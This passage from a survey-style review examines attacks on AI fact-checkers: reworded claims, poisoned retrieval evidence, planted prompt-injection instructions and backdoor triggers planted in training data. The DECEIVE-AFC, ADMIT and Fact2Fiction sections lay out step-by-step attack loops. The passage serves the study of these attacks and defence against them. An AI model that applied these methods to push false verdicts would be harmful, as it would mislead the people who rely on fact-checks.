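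True claims were easier to overturn. With correct evidence, a random technique made RoBERTa reject 39% of the true FEVER claims it had accepted before, and 45% of those from FEVEROUS. Without evidence, the figures were 22% and 30%. One likely reason is that this verifier had to answer "true" or "false". If a claim reworded as a slogan no longer matches the evidence, "not enough evidence" may be the natural answer, and a model without that option seems to answer "false" instead. It's unclear how useful this would be to an attacker, who doesn't usually control the wording of an accurate report but could post a distorted version and circulate the verdict on it.

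The weakness also appeared in a Llama model of 8 billion parameters that hadn't been trained on the benchmarks. Its accuracy on FEVER fell from 89.3% to 77.1% under randomly chosen persuasion techniques. When RoBERTa was given evidence, plain paraphrasing lowered its accuracy by only 3 points, while persuasion lowered it by 18.

### Ten tries and a true-or-false answer

Outside a laboratory, an attacker rarely sees a checker's confidence. *CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany and Chiang, 2025) gives the attacker only a true-or-false answer and allows ten attempts per claim. One GPT-4o agent rewrites the claim. If the attempt fails, a second agent reads the record of earlier attempts and changes the first agent's instructions. It might ask for more literal wording if the meaning has drifted, or a simpler structure if the sentence reads badly. A rewrite counts only if it passes two similarity thresholds and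 a language model judges that it is coherent and keeps the claim's core meaning.

The test used 500 political statements fact-checked by PolitiFact. ClaimBuster is one of the oldest automated checkers. Verifact and ICL are the researchers' versions of two academic systems, both using Google search, and Perplexity is a commercial service that searches the web. The ASR here is the share of initially correct verdicts that became wrong. In the "fixed instructions" column, the attacker still had ten attempts but no second agent.

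| Checker | Accuracy before attack (%) | ASR, fixed instructions (%) | ASR, revised instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimBuster | 61.0 | 95.0 | 97.0 |
| Verifact | 82.4 | 35.9 | 40.3 |
| ICL | 71.2 | 20.1 | 30.4 |
| Perplexity | 86.2 | 14.6 | 20.0 |

Bethany and Chiang report an average of 46.9%, but without ClaimBuster it is about 30%. ClaimBuster often answered "not enough information" to reworded claims, which the researchers counted as wrong. The table also shows that a persistent attacker with one fixed set of instructions gets most of the benefit, except perhaps against ICL.

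The successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals and much harder to read. They also contained more words like "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". Such words raise the same doubts about validity as the hedges and reported speech in the previous section. Three graduate students had rated 200 pairs of claims to set the thresholds, and none of the rewrites they rejected would have passed. But they were told to accept differences in the level of detail as long as the fundamental idea survived. This standard is looser than AtomEval's, so some of the successful rewrites would probably fail its gate.

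### DECEIVE-AFC and its stand-in checker

*DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed the need to query the target while preparing the attack. The system develops its reworded claims on a stand-in checker, the surrogate, and then tries them on other checkers. It has ten methods of rewording, grouped into three families by what they disturb.

Attacks on the search engine reword the claim so that it looks less like the pages that would settle it. They use rare synonyms, describe people and places without naming them, add irrelevant background, or scatter the key terms across several clauses. The checker then writes a poor query and retrieves poor evidence, so its verdict may be wrong even if its reasoning is sound.

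Attacks in the reasoning family target the model that reads the evidence. They add true but irrelevant statements, nest clauses, use double negatives, or put the claim in conditional or speculative form. Ou and colleagues say that the speculative form preserves the claim's truth value, but hedging a claim can change it.

The remaining family, structural complexity, makes the checker answer several questions instead of one. A claim about Sean Connery might identify him only through a film and its lead actor. The checker has to work out who the claim is about before it can look up the fact, and a mistake at either step can make the verdict wrong.

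Several components work together in a loop of up to ten rounds:

1. The generator, GPT-4o, writes a new version of the claim using a chosen method. It remembers its earlier versions and the feedback on them.
2. The surrogate, a GPT-4o model with web search, returns a verdict and a justification. It has no memory of earlier versions, so they can't affect its answer.
3. The evaluator, also GPT-4o, compares this result with the one for the original claim. It looks at whether the verdict flipped and how far the justification moved.
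4. The semantic guard checks that the new version still means the same thing.
5. The planner decides whether to stop, refine the current version, try another method from the same family or change family.

Black-box access is enough because the checker uses the claim to write its queries, select relevant evidence and reason about that evidence. The surrogate's justifications give the attacker more information than a verdict alone, and the attacker can query it as often as the budget allows without alerting the real target's operator. However, the method depends on different checkers making similar mistakes.

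Reworded claims often changed the verdict in a test on 1,642 real-world claims from the MOCHEG benchmark, 817 true and 825 false. The test targeted DEFAME and two other checkers that search the web, HiSS and LEMMA. HiSS splits a claim into smaller claims and answers questions about each. LEMMA generates several search queries and adds the results to its reasoning. For comparison, the researchers also tried four kinds of spelling change from Mamta and Cocarascu.

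| Checker | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy under DECEIVE-AFC (%) | ASR, DECEIVE-AFC (%) | ASR, spelling changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 77.5 | 61.9 | 19.5 | 4.3–8.5 |
| LEMMA | 66.1 | 51.1 | 18.8 | 6.7–12.1 |
| DEFAME | 78.7 | 53.7 | 31.4 | 5.8–8.9 |

The ASR counts wrong verdicts on rewordings that pass the validity tests. DEFAME is close to useless under attack, because a program that always answered "false" would score 50.2% on these claims. The spelling changes had far less effect. The heaviest of them, LEET, garbled the text so badly that HiSS often refused to answer, so the table's range for HiSS excludes LEET. The comparison somewhat favors DECEIVE-AFC, which had ten rounds to work on each claim, while the spelling changes were random. Ou and colleagues don't separate false claims judged "true" from true claims judged "false", and only the first kind of error helps someone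 who wants a falsehood accepted.

These results don't show how the best checkers of late 2026 would perform. CAMOUFLAGE's targets ran on GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2-VL-72B and Perplexity's cheapest model, and Ou and colleagues don't say which models ran their three target systems. A limited search found no tests of these attacks against models released in 2026. Stronger checkers may do better, but an attacker can use a stronger model too. A more accurate checker also isn't always harder to fool. Verifact beat ICL by 11 points on the original statements, yet CAMOUFLAGE fooled Verifact more often.

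### Are DECEIVE-AFC's successes valid?

During the loop, the semantic guard requires an embedding similarity of at least 0.85, and an inference model must find that the original and the rewording each follow from the other. This two-way test is stricter than AtomEval's one-way test.

For the final count, Ou and colleagues relaxed both tests, lowering the similarity threshold to 0.70 and requiring only that the inference model find no explicit contradiction. The relaxed tests would let through some serious omissions, such as dropping "made in 2010" from the false claim about *Reign Over Me*. People reviewed every case that passed only the relaxed tests, and they should have caught an omission this plain. But the paper doesn't report how many successes needed the relaxed tests or how often the reviewers agreed, so it's hard to know how much of DEFAME's 31.4% depends on the reviewers' judgement.

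In an experiment on the surrogate, the system with the guard flipped 42.1% of verdicts and achieved a valid success rate of 36.6%. When the researchers removed the guard from the loop but kept the final validity tests, flips rose slightly to 43.3%, while valid successes fell to 23.1%. About 87% of the flips were valid with the guard, compared with 53% without it. An attacker who optimises only for a changed verdict will apparently often get one by changing what is claimed. The guard prevents much of this by making the generator try again, and it reduces flips only slightly.

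The experiment supports the method, but it doesn't show how strict the final tests were, because both versions were given the same tests. A fairer comparison with the earlier results would apply AtomEval's gate, or a similar one, to DECEIVE-AFC's successful claims and report the validity-aware rate.

### Hiding a fact-check that already exists

The surrogate was right on 90.5% of the original claims, well above any of the three targets. Ou and colleagues explain that the surrogate can often find a published fact-check that contains the claim and its verdict. The checker is then mostly looking up an answer. If a rewording stops the search from finding that article, the checker has to assess the claim from other evidence, which is much harder. Under attack, the surrogate's accuracy fell to 57.4%.

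Some of the attack's success may therefore come from hiding the claim's match with an existing fact-check. The search-engine methods seem well suited to this because they remove the names and distinctive phrases that the claim shares with that fact-check. Ou and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They found that justifications changed more when attacks succeeded than when they failed, but a justification for the opposite verdict would differ from the original anyway.

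The case is stronger for ClaimBuster. CAMOUFLAGE attacked a part of the service called "fact_matcher", whose name suggests that it compares a claim with earlier fact-checks, and every statement in the test came from PolitiFact. If rewording a claim broke the match, the service would probably return "not enough information", which Bethany and Chiang counted as a wrong verdict. That would explain why the attack succeeded on 97% of claims against ClaimBuster but 20% against Perplexity.

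DEFAME's developers set it to exclude major fact-checking sites, but Ou and colleagues don't say whether they kept that setting. If they did, a hidden fact-check can't explain most of DEFAME's 31.4%, the highest rate among their three targets.

Researchers could answer the question directly by recording whether the published fact-check appears in the search results before and after each rewording. Running the attack again with fact-checking sites blocked would also help. If most of the effect disappeared, the attack would mainly threaten checkers that rely on earlier fact-checks. That would still be a serious weakness, because old falsehoods circulate for years and a small change of wording could keep a checker from finding an existing verdict. But a new falsehood has no published fact-check to hide, so the success rates measured on MOCHEG and PolitiFact claims would probably overstate how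 well the attack works on new falsehoods.

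## False evidence planted for the checker to find

A new false claim has no published fact-check to contradict it, and there is often little other evidence about it. An attacker can leave the wording of such a claim unchanged and instead poison the evidence, by adding documents to the knowledge base or altering existing ones.

A planted document has to meet two conditions. The retriever must pick it, and it must then outweigh the honest evidence that the model reads alongside it. In the notation used earlier, a planted document $T'$ gets past the retriever for a query $Q$ only if

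$$S(Q,T') > S(Q,T_k)$$

where $T_k$ is the honest document that would otherwise take the last of the $k$ places. In the two-number example with the gardening claim, $k$ was 2, the news report scored 0.96 and the page of planting tips scored 0.8. A planted page that repeats the claim word for word would score close to 1 and push out the planting tips. The model would still read the news report, so the planted page would have to be the more convincing of the two. If the attacker planted two such pages, the news report would drop out as well, and the model would have no honest evidence to weigh.

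Planted text that ranks highly is useless unless it also pushes the verifier towards a particular wrong label. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, give the example of gibberish that ranks first but is ignored by the verifier. For the true claim that Amazon asked the public for donations to cover contractors' sick leave, their language model wrote a flat denial, a contrary report attributed to a named organisation, a different explanation for the same events, a statement that the help covered only corporate staff, and an audit that found no record of any appeal. The researchers planted such passages only in a verifier's training evidence and tested it on clean evidence, so its accuracy losses can't be compared with those from documents planted at the time of a check.

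### Hiding true evidence and planting false evidence

People manipulated evidence on Wikipedia by hand before researchers automated the process. *Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2023) cites edits that hid true evidence by deleting political scandals. It also cites an edit that planted a more favourable account of a medical procedure by changing its description from "controversial" to "well documented and studied".

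Researchers have automated both hiding real evidence and planting false evidence, and tested these attacks on FEVER claims such as "Weekly Idol is hosted by Yoo Jae Suk". The claim is false, and the evidence names the show's real hosts. A paraphrasing model can hide that evidence by replacing the names with "a comedian and a rapper", which is still true but no longer settles the claim. Another method uses look-alike letters to keep the fact-checking model from recognising the names. To plant evidence, the attack uses a language model to write a sentence that names Yoo Jae Suk as a host.

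The main target was KGAT, a BERT-based system that reads at most five sentences per claim. Before the attack, it labelled 89.0% of supported claims and 71.2% of refuted claims correctly. Replacing the original evidence with a copy containing look-alike letters cut its accuracy on supported claims to 39.7%, but adding the altered copy beside the original left accuracy almost unchanged at 88.3%. Planting false sentences worked both ways, lowering accuracy on refuted claims to 49.2% when they replaced the original evidence and to 51.2% when they were added beside it.

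To hide evidence by these methods, an attacker therefore needs control over the honest source, such as a newspaper's website. Planting evidence requires only a place to publish, which probably explains why later research has concentrated on it. An attacker can also hide evidence by adding text. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, describes "jamming" documents that make correct evidence harder to find or use. As the gardening example shows, enough planted pages will also crowd out the honest ones.

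Abdelnabi and Fritz also found that planted text works better if the attacker tests it first. When they generated several versions and kept the one that a stand-in verifier rated most supportive of the claim, the checker's accuracy on refuted claims fell to 38.4%. The planted sentences did about as much damage when the researchers paraphrased the claims afterwards, so the attacker didn't need to know the exact wording the checker would receive.

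### Fabricated articles and missing evidence

An earlier study, *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems* (Du, Bosselut and Manning, 2022), showed that planting could work on a large scale. They gave each claim as a headline to Grover, a language model trained to write news articles, and added ten fabricated articles per claim to the knowledge base, a method they call AdvAdd. On a mix of refuted and "not enough evidence" claims from FEVER, the accuracy of the verifier KGAT fell from 70.8% to 29.0%. When only one fabricated sentence per claim reached the verifier, accuracy was still only 34.1%.

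To check whether the damage came from losing useful evidence, the researchers replaced the fabricated passages with random ones from Wikipedia. Accuracy fell by only about 7%, so most of the effect came from the content of the fabricated passages. Real web pages on the same subjects lowered KGAT's accuracy only slightly, to 67.1%, though few people argue online about the sort of facts in FEVER.

Claims with no evidence either way were the easiest to manipulate. KGAT's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 42.5% on refuted claims, but from 69.0% to 15.6% on claims it should have labelled "not enough evidence". Du and colleagues link this to "data voids", subjects on which a search finds little or nothing. A breaking news story can be a data void for its first few hours, when people most want it checked.

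These older verifiers seem to have accepted almost any sentence that agreed with the claim. When Du and colleagues appended the claim itself to a relevant Wikipedia article, the accuracy of another system, CorefBERT, fell from 73.1% to 4.8%. Abdelnabi and Fritz planted evidence contradicting 150 true claims, and in many cases the verifier kept its "supported" verdict even though the planted sentences outnumbered the genuine ones. They suggest that the models responded to any agreement and ignored disagreement because they had never trained on conflicting evidence. If so, the models' apparent resistance to attacks on true claims has the same cause as their weakness on false ones.

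AdvAdd had some unrealistic advantages. The FEVER systems find Wikipedia articles through the names in a claim, and the researchers assumed that the fabricated articles would have suitable titles. Grover also copied the claim word for word in about 20% of cases, and the systems were wrong more often on those.

### PoisonedRAG and the problem of honest evidence

Most later studies compare their attacks with PoisonedRAG, by Zou and colleagues, which handles persuasion and retrieval separately. The attacker uses a language model to write a short passage that leads the target model to the attacker's answer, then puts the target question in front of the passage so that it gets retrieved. For a fact-checker, the claim takes the place of the question. Qazi and colleagues cite success rates of 90% to 99% against GPT-4 with five passages per question.

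That result comes from question answering, and fact-checkers should be harder to fool. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *ADMIT* that most such attacks assume the model reads only the planted passages. A fact-checker usually retrieves some reliable evidence as well, and a passage that misleads a model on its own may fail when the model also reads a news report that contradicts it.

ADMIT is their attempt to write passages that survive this comparison. Like DECEIVE-AFC, it uses a stand-in checker, so the attacker never has to query the real one:

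1. A language model turns the claim into several search queries, and the attacker collects about three passages from the web that contradict the desired verdict. These imitate the honest evidence that the real checker will probably find.
2. GPT-4o writes a false passage of up to 50 words.
3. A stand-in verifier, also GPT-4o, judges the claim using the honest passages and the false one together.
4. If the verdict is still correct, the writer receives the result, explains why the passage failed and tries again, for up to 50 attempts. The system clears its memory every few attempts, because otherwise it tends to make small edits to a passage that has already failed.
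5. The attacker puts the search queries in front of the finished passage to help the retriever find it.

The passage $p$ is ready when

$$\tilde{f}(C, R \cup \{p\}) = V^{*}$$

where $\tilde{f}$ is the stand-in verifier, $C$ the claim, $R$ the honest passages and $V^{*}$ the verdict that the attacker wants.

One of their examples is the false claim that the capital of the Netherlands is not Amsterdam. A flat denial failed to fool the verifier, as did invented legal reforms. The version that worked admitted that Amsterdam is the constitutional capital but stressed that the country is governed from The Hague. The verifier clearly erred, since this passage concedes the fact that refutes the claim. The passage gave more weight to a true detail already in the honest evidence, so a checker that only looked for invented facts might miss it.

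Writing a passage that fooled the stand-in took only one attempt for 41 of 100 FEVER claims and five or fewer for 65, and each successful passage cost 1.3 cents on average. Of nine models that Wu and colleagues asked to write such passages, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever refused, on 6.5% to 23% of claims depending on the subject.

### One false passage among ten

The tests used 100 claims from each of four collections: FEVER, HealthVer (health), SciFact (science) and Climate-FEVER. Eleven language models served as verifiers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of claims whose verdict went from "supported" to "refuted" or the reverse, so a change to "not enough evidence" doesn't count. The table gives the results for three of the models when the retriever returned ten passages.

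| Verifier | Planted passages | FEVER ASR (%) | HealthVer ASR (%) | SciFact ASR (%) | Climate-FEVER ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 44 | 21 | 48 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 63 | 59 | 82 | 67 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 58 | 43 | 54 | 57 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 73 | 76 | 85 | 76 |
| o1-mini | 1 | 50 | 40 | 46 | 55 |
| o1-mini | 5 | 59 | 64 | 66 | 61 |

With one planted passage among ten, the attack reversed 21% to 58% of verdicts from the three models in the table. Across all eleven models, it reversed 21% to 69%, or about 50% on average. These rates are high given that up to nine of the passages were honest. Of the three models in the table, the attack worked least well on GPT-4o, even though the attacker also used GPT-4o as a stand-in for the target model.

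Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were not clearly safer. The three in the study averaged 50% with one planted passage, compared with 39% for the other commercial models and 56% for the open ones. Wu and colleagues also attacked an agent that searches repeatedly and reflects on what it finds. One planted passage per claim reversed 37% to 65% of its verdicts, and five reversed 88% to 94%. They observed that the agent tended to settle on a definite answer even when its evidence conflicted.

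ADMIT's refinement matters less when the attacker can plant only one passage. In that case, a simpler attack called CorruptRAG did better on HealthVer against all three models in the table. Its passages assert that many sources on the subject are out of date and that the latest data show the opposite, which gives the model a reason to discount all the honest passages. ADMIT overtook CorruptRAG on HealthVer as the number of planted passages rose.

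The attack's success depended heavily on what the model already knew. In a separate test, ADMIT's ASR was 52% on claims where the model's own knowledge, the honest evidence and the correct label all agreed. It rose to 75% where the model's knowledge conflicted with the retrieved evidence, and to 98% where neither the model's knowledge nor the evidence gave an answer. The 98% result shows the data void problem in much newer models than the ones Du and colleagues tested.

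In at least one of the successful attacks that Wu and colleagues published, the justification contradicted the false verdict, although they report that the two always matched. The claim was that Florida is the only state bordering both the Gulf of Mexico and the Atlantic, and the planted passage falsely stated that Alabama has an Atlantic coast. The model o1-mini answered "refuted" but wrote in its justification that only Florida borders both. An attentive reader would notice the contradiction, but only by reading the justification as well as the label.

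### What a rate of 0.93 in a million leaves out

ADMIT's main reported result is an average attack success rate of 86% at a poisoning rate of 0.93 in a million. The poisoning rate is the number of passages planted for one claim divided by the number of passages in the corpus. The reported poisoning rate fits FEVER and Climate-FEVER, where the attack adds five passages to about 5.4 million. SciFact's corpus has only 5,183 passages, so planting five gives a rate of about 0.1%, roughly a thousand times higher.

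The size of the corpus has little to do with what persuades the model, because the model never reads most of it. A more useful figure is the attacker's share of the retrieved passages. If the attacker plants $m$ passages, the retriever returns a fraction $r$ of them and the model reads $k$ passages in total, that share is

$$\frac{m r}{k}$$

The 86% average attack success rate (ASR) corresponds to the test in which the attacker planted five passages and the retriever returned five. On FEVER, the retriever found 96% of the planted passages, so they made up 96% of the evidence it returned. The share was lowest on HealthVer, at 89%. The model was therefore reading almost entirely false evidence, so it is unsurprising that its verdict usually changed. When the attacker planted one passage and the retriever returned ten, the planted share of the corpus was a fifth as large, but the planted share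 of the retrieved evidence fell to 10%, and the average ASR fell to about 50%.

The tiny rate does show how easily a handful of passages can outrank millions of others. They rank highly because the attacker writes each one to match one claim, while almost all the other passages are about something else. Embedding-based retrievers returned about 82% of the planted passages even when the attacker hadn't put the search queries in front of the text, and about 96% when the attacker had.

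*GPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that gives every checker the same claim and the same collected documents, then raises the share of those documents that are malicious. Because the claim and its correct label stay fixed, any loss of accuracy must come from the evidence. Results reported by this share would be more useful and much easier to compare than those based on the size of a corpus.

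### Fact2Fiction's attack on sub-questions

Some checkers split a claim into sub-questions and search for evidence on each, so a planted passage written for the whole claim may not match these narrower searches. Fact2Fiction, an attack that He and colleagues published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, tailors planted documents to the sub-questions instead.

The attacker first submits the claim to the checker and keeps the verdict and justification. A language model called the Planner then writes up to ten sub-questions meant to resemble the checker's, and for each one it chooses a false answer that contradicts the justification. The checker had rejected the gardening claim because people remain free to grow food and trade it. A false answer describing strict registration rules for sharing and trading food would contradict that reasoning directly, while one that only mentioned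 restrictions on gardening would not. Planning all the answers together keeps them from contradicting one another.

The Planner next decides how many documents each sub-question should get. It scores the importance of each question from 0 to 10, judging by how much the justification relied on it. With a budget of $m$ documents, question $k$ receives

$$m_k = m \cdot \frac{w_k}{\sum_s w_s}$$

documents, rounded to a whole number, where $w_k$ is its score. Suppose the attacker has eight documents for the gardening claim and three sub-questions. Whether the bill bans gardening scores 5, whether it restricts trading food scores 2, and how the public reacted scores 1. The scores add up to 8, so the questions receive 8 × 5/8 = 5 documents, 8 × 2/8 = 2 and 8 × 1/8 = 1. An equal division would have given each question two or three. Since the checker keeps five documents per search, five good matches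 on the decisive question could fill its whole list.

Finally, the Planner generates up to five search queries that the checker might use for each sub-question. A second model, the Executor, writes documents of up to 30 words that give the planned answers, and starts each document with one of these queries.

He et al. tested the attack on DEFAME with 269 AVeriTeC claims and on InFact with 274, and counted only complete reversals as successes. The percentages at the top of the table are poisoning rates for a single claim's evidence, so 1% means about 8 planted documents added to 823 honest ones, and 8% means about 66.

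| Attack | DEFAME ASR at 1% | DEFAME ASR at 8% | InFact ASR at 1% | InFact ASR at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim planted as its own evidence | 17.8 | 18.2 | 14.6 | 16.4 |
| Prompt injection | 19.3 | 21.2 | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| PoisonedRAG | 33.5 | 42.4 | 35.8 | 45.3 |
| Fact2Fiction | 42.4 | 63.6 | 46.0 | 59.9 |
| Without answers aimed at the justification | 40.9 | 59.9 | 43.4 | 53.3 |
| Without division by importance | 34.6 | 59.6 | 33.6 | 56.9 |
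| Without guessed queries | 39.4 | 49.4 | 43.4 | 47.8 |

At 1%, Fact2Fiction reversed 42.4% of verdicts on DEFAME and 46.0% on InFact, about 9 and 10 points more than PoisonedRAG. Against a simple checker that searches once with the whole claim, the two attacks did almost equally well, at 43.4% and 42.4%. Splitting the claim therefore gives some protection against PoisonedRAG, and Fact2Fiction removes most of that protection.

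PoisonedRAG also levels off. On DEFAME, its attack success rate was 45.0% at a 4% poisoning rate and lower at 8%, while Fact2Fiction's kept rising. More copies of the same argument apparently add little, whereas documents on different sub-questions can still affect parts of the check that earlier documents missed.

The planting rate understates the attacker's share of the retrieved evidence. At a rate of 1%, planted documents made up 64.8% of what DEFAME retrieved under Fact2Fiction and 25.4% of what InFact retrieved. At 8%, the shares were 95.1% and 82.7%, and the attack was also hiding most of the honest evidence. The InFact result at 1% is more worrying, because the attack reversed nearly half the verdicts even though three-quarters of the retrieved evidence was honest.

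At 1%, PoisonedRAG's documents made up 65.6% of DEFAME's evidence, slightly more than Fact2Fiction's, yet PoisonedRAG reversed fewer verdicts. Retrieval alone therefore doesn't explain Fact2Fiction's advantage. The content of Fact2Fiction's documents, or their spread across the sub-questions, must account for the difference.

### What each part of the attack contributes

The last three rows of the table come from ablations, in which the researchers removed one part of the attack and ran it again. Dividing the documents among sub-questions by importance mattered most when documents were scarce. Without it, the ASR at 1% fell by 7.8 points on DEFAME and 12.4 on InFact, where the attack then did slightly worse than PoisonedRAG. The drop was probably this large because eight documents spread evenly over ten sub-questions are fewer than one per question, and some go to questions that hardly affect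 the verdict. With 66 documents there are enough for every question, and the ASR fell by only 3 or 4 points.

The guessed queries show the opposite pattern. Removing them weakened the attack by about 3 points at 1%, but by 14.2 points on DEFAME and 12.1 on InFact at 8%. Without them, the attacker put the whole claim in front of every document, as PoisonedRAG does. A few such documents can still appear in the results, but they match too few of the searches for many more to be retrieved.

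Prompt injection was a weak attack in these tests. The planted text told the model which verdict to give when asked about the claim. He and colleagues argue that retrievers rarely pick such instructions because they don't resemble evidence. Their figures for DEFAME don't support this explanation, since the instructions made up 42.9% of the retrieved documents at 1%. The model apparently processed the instructions but mostly didn't follow them. The attack was barely more effective than planting the claim alone, which the instruction already contains.

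Wu and colleagues found something similar with GPT-4o, where one planted instruction reversed 6% to 18% of verdicts. Llama-3.3-70B was more susceptible, with 31% to 50% reversed. On FEVER, however, its rate fell from 39% with one instruction to 14% with five, perhaps because the repetition made the manipulation more obvious. Both studies used short, blunt instructions, so better-disguised ones might succeed more often.

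### Explanations that help readers and attackers

When a fact-checker justifies its verdict, both readers and attackers can see what the verdict depends on. He and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between transparency and security. They report that access to justifications raises the attack success rate by up to 12.4 percentage points.

That figure is the loss on InFact when the attacker divided the documents equally, and it probably overstates what the justification was worth. An attacker who had never seen a justification could still treat some sub-questions as more important than others. A language model could guess from the gardening claim alone that the text of the Food Bill matters more than the public's reaction to it. A fairer test would compare scores based on the justification with scores based on such guesses. Aiming the false answers at the justification, the part of the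 attack that depends on it most directly, added only 1.5 points on DEFAME and 2.6 on InFact at the 1% rate, but 3.7 and 6.6 points at 8%.

Withholding justifications also wouldn't stop other attacks. PoisonedRAG doesn't use them, and ADMIT gets its feedback from a stand-in for the target checker. An attacker could also ask a public chatbot to check the same claim, and its explanation might be close enough to the withheld justification.

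Hiding justifications would also deprive readers of one of their few chances to notice planted evidence. If a justification rests on a page from an unknown website, a reader can open the page and judge it, but a reader who sees only the verdict "supported" cannot. This protection is limited, because planted evidence can deceive human readers too, as Abdelnabi and Fritz point out. Du and colleagues found that crowd workers identified only 23.6% of machine-written passages, even though the passages came from a much weaker generation of models. Even so, hiding the explanation from everyone seems hard to justify for a reduction of a few points in attack success rate (ASR). Limiting how many drafts one user can submit, or how quickly, might make probing harder while keeping justifications public, though neither study tested this.

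### From a test collection to the live web

In all of these experiments, the researchers inserted the documents directly into the collection that the checker searched. A live search engine would have to find the attacker's page and rank it above established sites. Its ranking can depend on links, reputation and signs of spam, which don't affect an embedding score. The success rates therefore apply only if the attacker has already got the page into the top search results.

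A planted page is harder to get in front of a checker when the story is well covered, because it would compete with major news outlets. For a fresh rumour about an obscure person, there may be hardly any competition. Wang and colleagues warn about attackers who use generative engine optimisation, which means designing pages so that AI search tools find and cite them, and some propaganda networks already publish on a large scale. If a checker uses a stored copy of Wikipedia, a false edit needs to survive only until someone makes the copy, even if editors remove it from the site soon afterwards. Qazi and colleagues cite 2024 research which found that an attacker could get malicious content into widely used datasets, including Wikipedia snapshots, for under $60.

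Timing could also hinder Fact2Fiction. Its attacker reads the checker's justification before writing any documents, so the documents will normally be newer than the claim. DEFAME's live search excludes pages published after the claim, so it would miss the planted documents unless the attacker falsified their dates or tested the claim before releasing it. A checker in everyday use might not apply that rule, because later reporting often settles a claim.

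The planted documents were also unlike ordinary web pages. They were only 30 or 50 words long, and many began with a search query or the claim itself. A real page would need a publisher, a date and a web address, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests left out such signs of credibility. A model given the sources might weigh a passage from a national statistics office differently from one on a week-old blog. The tests also mostly lacked filters for suspicious evidence, which a later section covers.

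Having to plant passages for each claim limits the scale of an attack, though perhaps less than it first appears. When ADMIT put specific queries in front of its passages, they were almost never retrieved for other claims. But in a test that planted passages for 100 HealthVer claims at once, with only broad keywords such as "COVID-19" in front, 26% of the claims were influenced by passages written for a different claim. Many HealthVer claims cover the same few subjects, as claims in a real disinformation campaign might.

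The results also depend on the model. He and colleagues ran their main tests with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from July 2024, as both the attacker and the checker. With other models inside DEFAME, Fact2Fiction's ASR at 1% dropped to 24.4% for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 25.5% for DeepSeek-V3, only about 3 or 4 points above PoisonedRAG. At 8%, it was about 46% for both models. These comparisons are somewhat noisy. The paper's main results give PoisonedRAG 33.5% on DEFAME at 1%, but an appendix gives 25.2% for what appears to be the same test.

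None of the models in these studies comes close to the strongest models of late 2026. A better checker might well resist more of the planted evidence, but attackers can use better models too. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote the planted documents and DEFAME still ran on GPT-4o-mini, Fact2Fiction's attack success rate rose from 42.4% to 50.9% at a 1% poisoning rate, and from 63.6% to 70.6% at 8%.

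## Backdoor triggers: what they are and how they are planted

An attacker who plants a backdoor in the checker's model could control some of its verdicts even if all the evidence is honest.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. A developer trains a small language model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" Users often suggest a wrong answer in the question, and the model learns to give the right one anyway. In some of the training examples, an attacker puts a short phrase in front of the question and changes the target answer to whatever the user suggested. The finished model corrects most users but agrees with anyone who includes the phrase. A fact-checker with this flaw would accept any false claim that contained the phrase.

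### High success with the trigger, normal accuracy without it

Jin, Zhang and colleagues, in *Backdoor Attack on Propagation-based Rumor Detectors*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, define a backdoor by two conditions. For a fact-checker, they become

$$f'(C \oplus t, E) = V^{*}$$

$$f'(C, E) = f(C, E)$$

where $f$ is the untampered checker, $f'$ is the backdoored one, $C$ is a claim, $E$ is the evidence, $C \oplus t$ is the claim with the trigger $t$ in it, and $V^{*}$ is the verdict the attacker wants. With the trigger, the checker returns the attacker's verdict. Without it, the checker behaves as if nobody had touched it.

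Real models meet these conditions only approximately, so researchers report the attack success rate (ASR) alongside clean accuracy. For backdoors, the ASR is the share of triggered test items to which the model assigns the attacker's label, usually counting only items for which that label is wrong. In the Peru example, a working backdoor has an ASR near 100% and leaves clean accuracy unchanged at about 88%.

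An attack that meets only one condition isn't much use. *Claim-Guided Textual Backdoor Attack for Practical Applications* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested several attacks on a BERT model that labels COVID-19 news as real or fake. One attack that used words as triggers changed the label of 95.5% of the targeted items, but it also cut clean accuracy from 97.0% to 87.0%, which a developer would probably notice.

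The ASR also needs a baseline, because a trigger phrase can cause errors even in a model that nobody has tampered with. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, added a phrase to negative film reviews and found that an untampered model classified 9.9% of them as positive. Their backdoored model classified 99.2% as positive, so the backdoor accounts for about 89 percentage points.

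### Universal triggers, ordinary bias and planted evidence

A universal adversarial trigger also changes a model's answer on many inputs, but the attacker finds it instead of planting it. In the usual method, the attacker adds a few placeholder words to many inputs and uses the model's internals to estimate which replacement words would most increase the chance of a wrong answer. The attacker swaps those in and repeats this until the phrase stops improving. *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (2020) reports a test on a fake-news detector trained on more than 4,000 articles. Adding the same three tokens to the end of each article cut the detector's accuracy to 5% on real news and 16% on fake news.

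When used against fact-checkers, this kind of search can find phrases that only appear to work. The most effective word may be a negation such as "nobody", which changes the claim's meaning, so the verdict should change too. In 2020, Atanasova and colleagues changed the search to penalise words that altered a claim's meaning, then trained a language model to write complete claims containing the remaining words. According to Liu and colleagues, these claims were grammatical and coherent, and the attack was especially good at turning "supported" verdicts into "refuted" ones. This makes the attack more useful for discrediting a true report than for getting a false one accepted.

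Universal triggers exploit shortcuts that a model has learned by accident, so the attacker has to use whatever words a search finds. Retraining the model may also remove those shortcuts. An attacker who plants a backdoor can choose the trigger words, which makes backdoors more flexible, but needs access to the training data or the weights.

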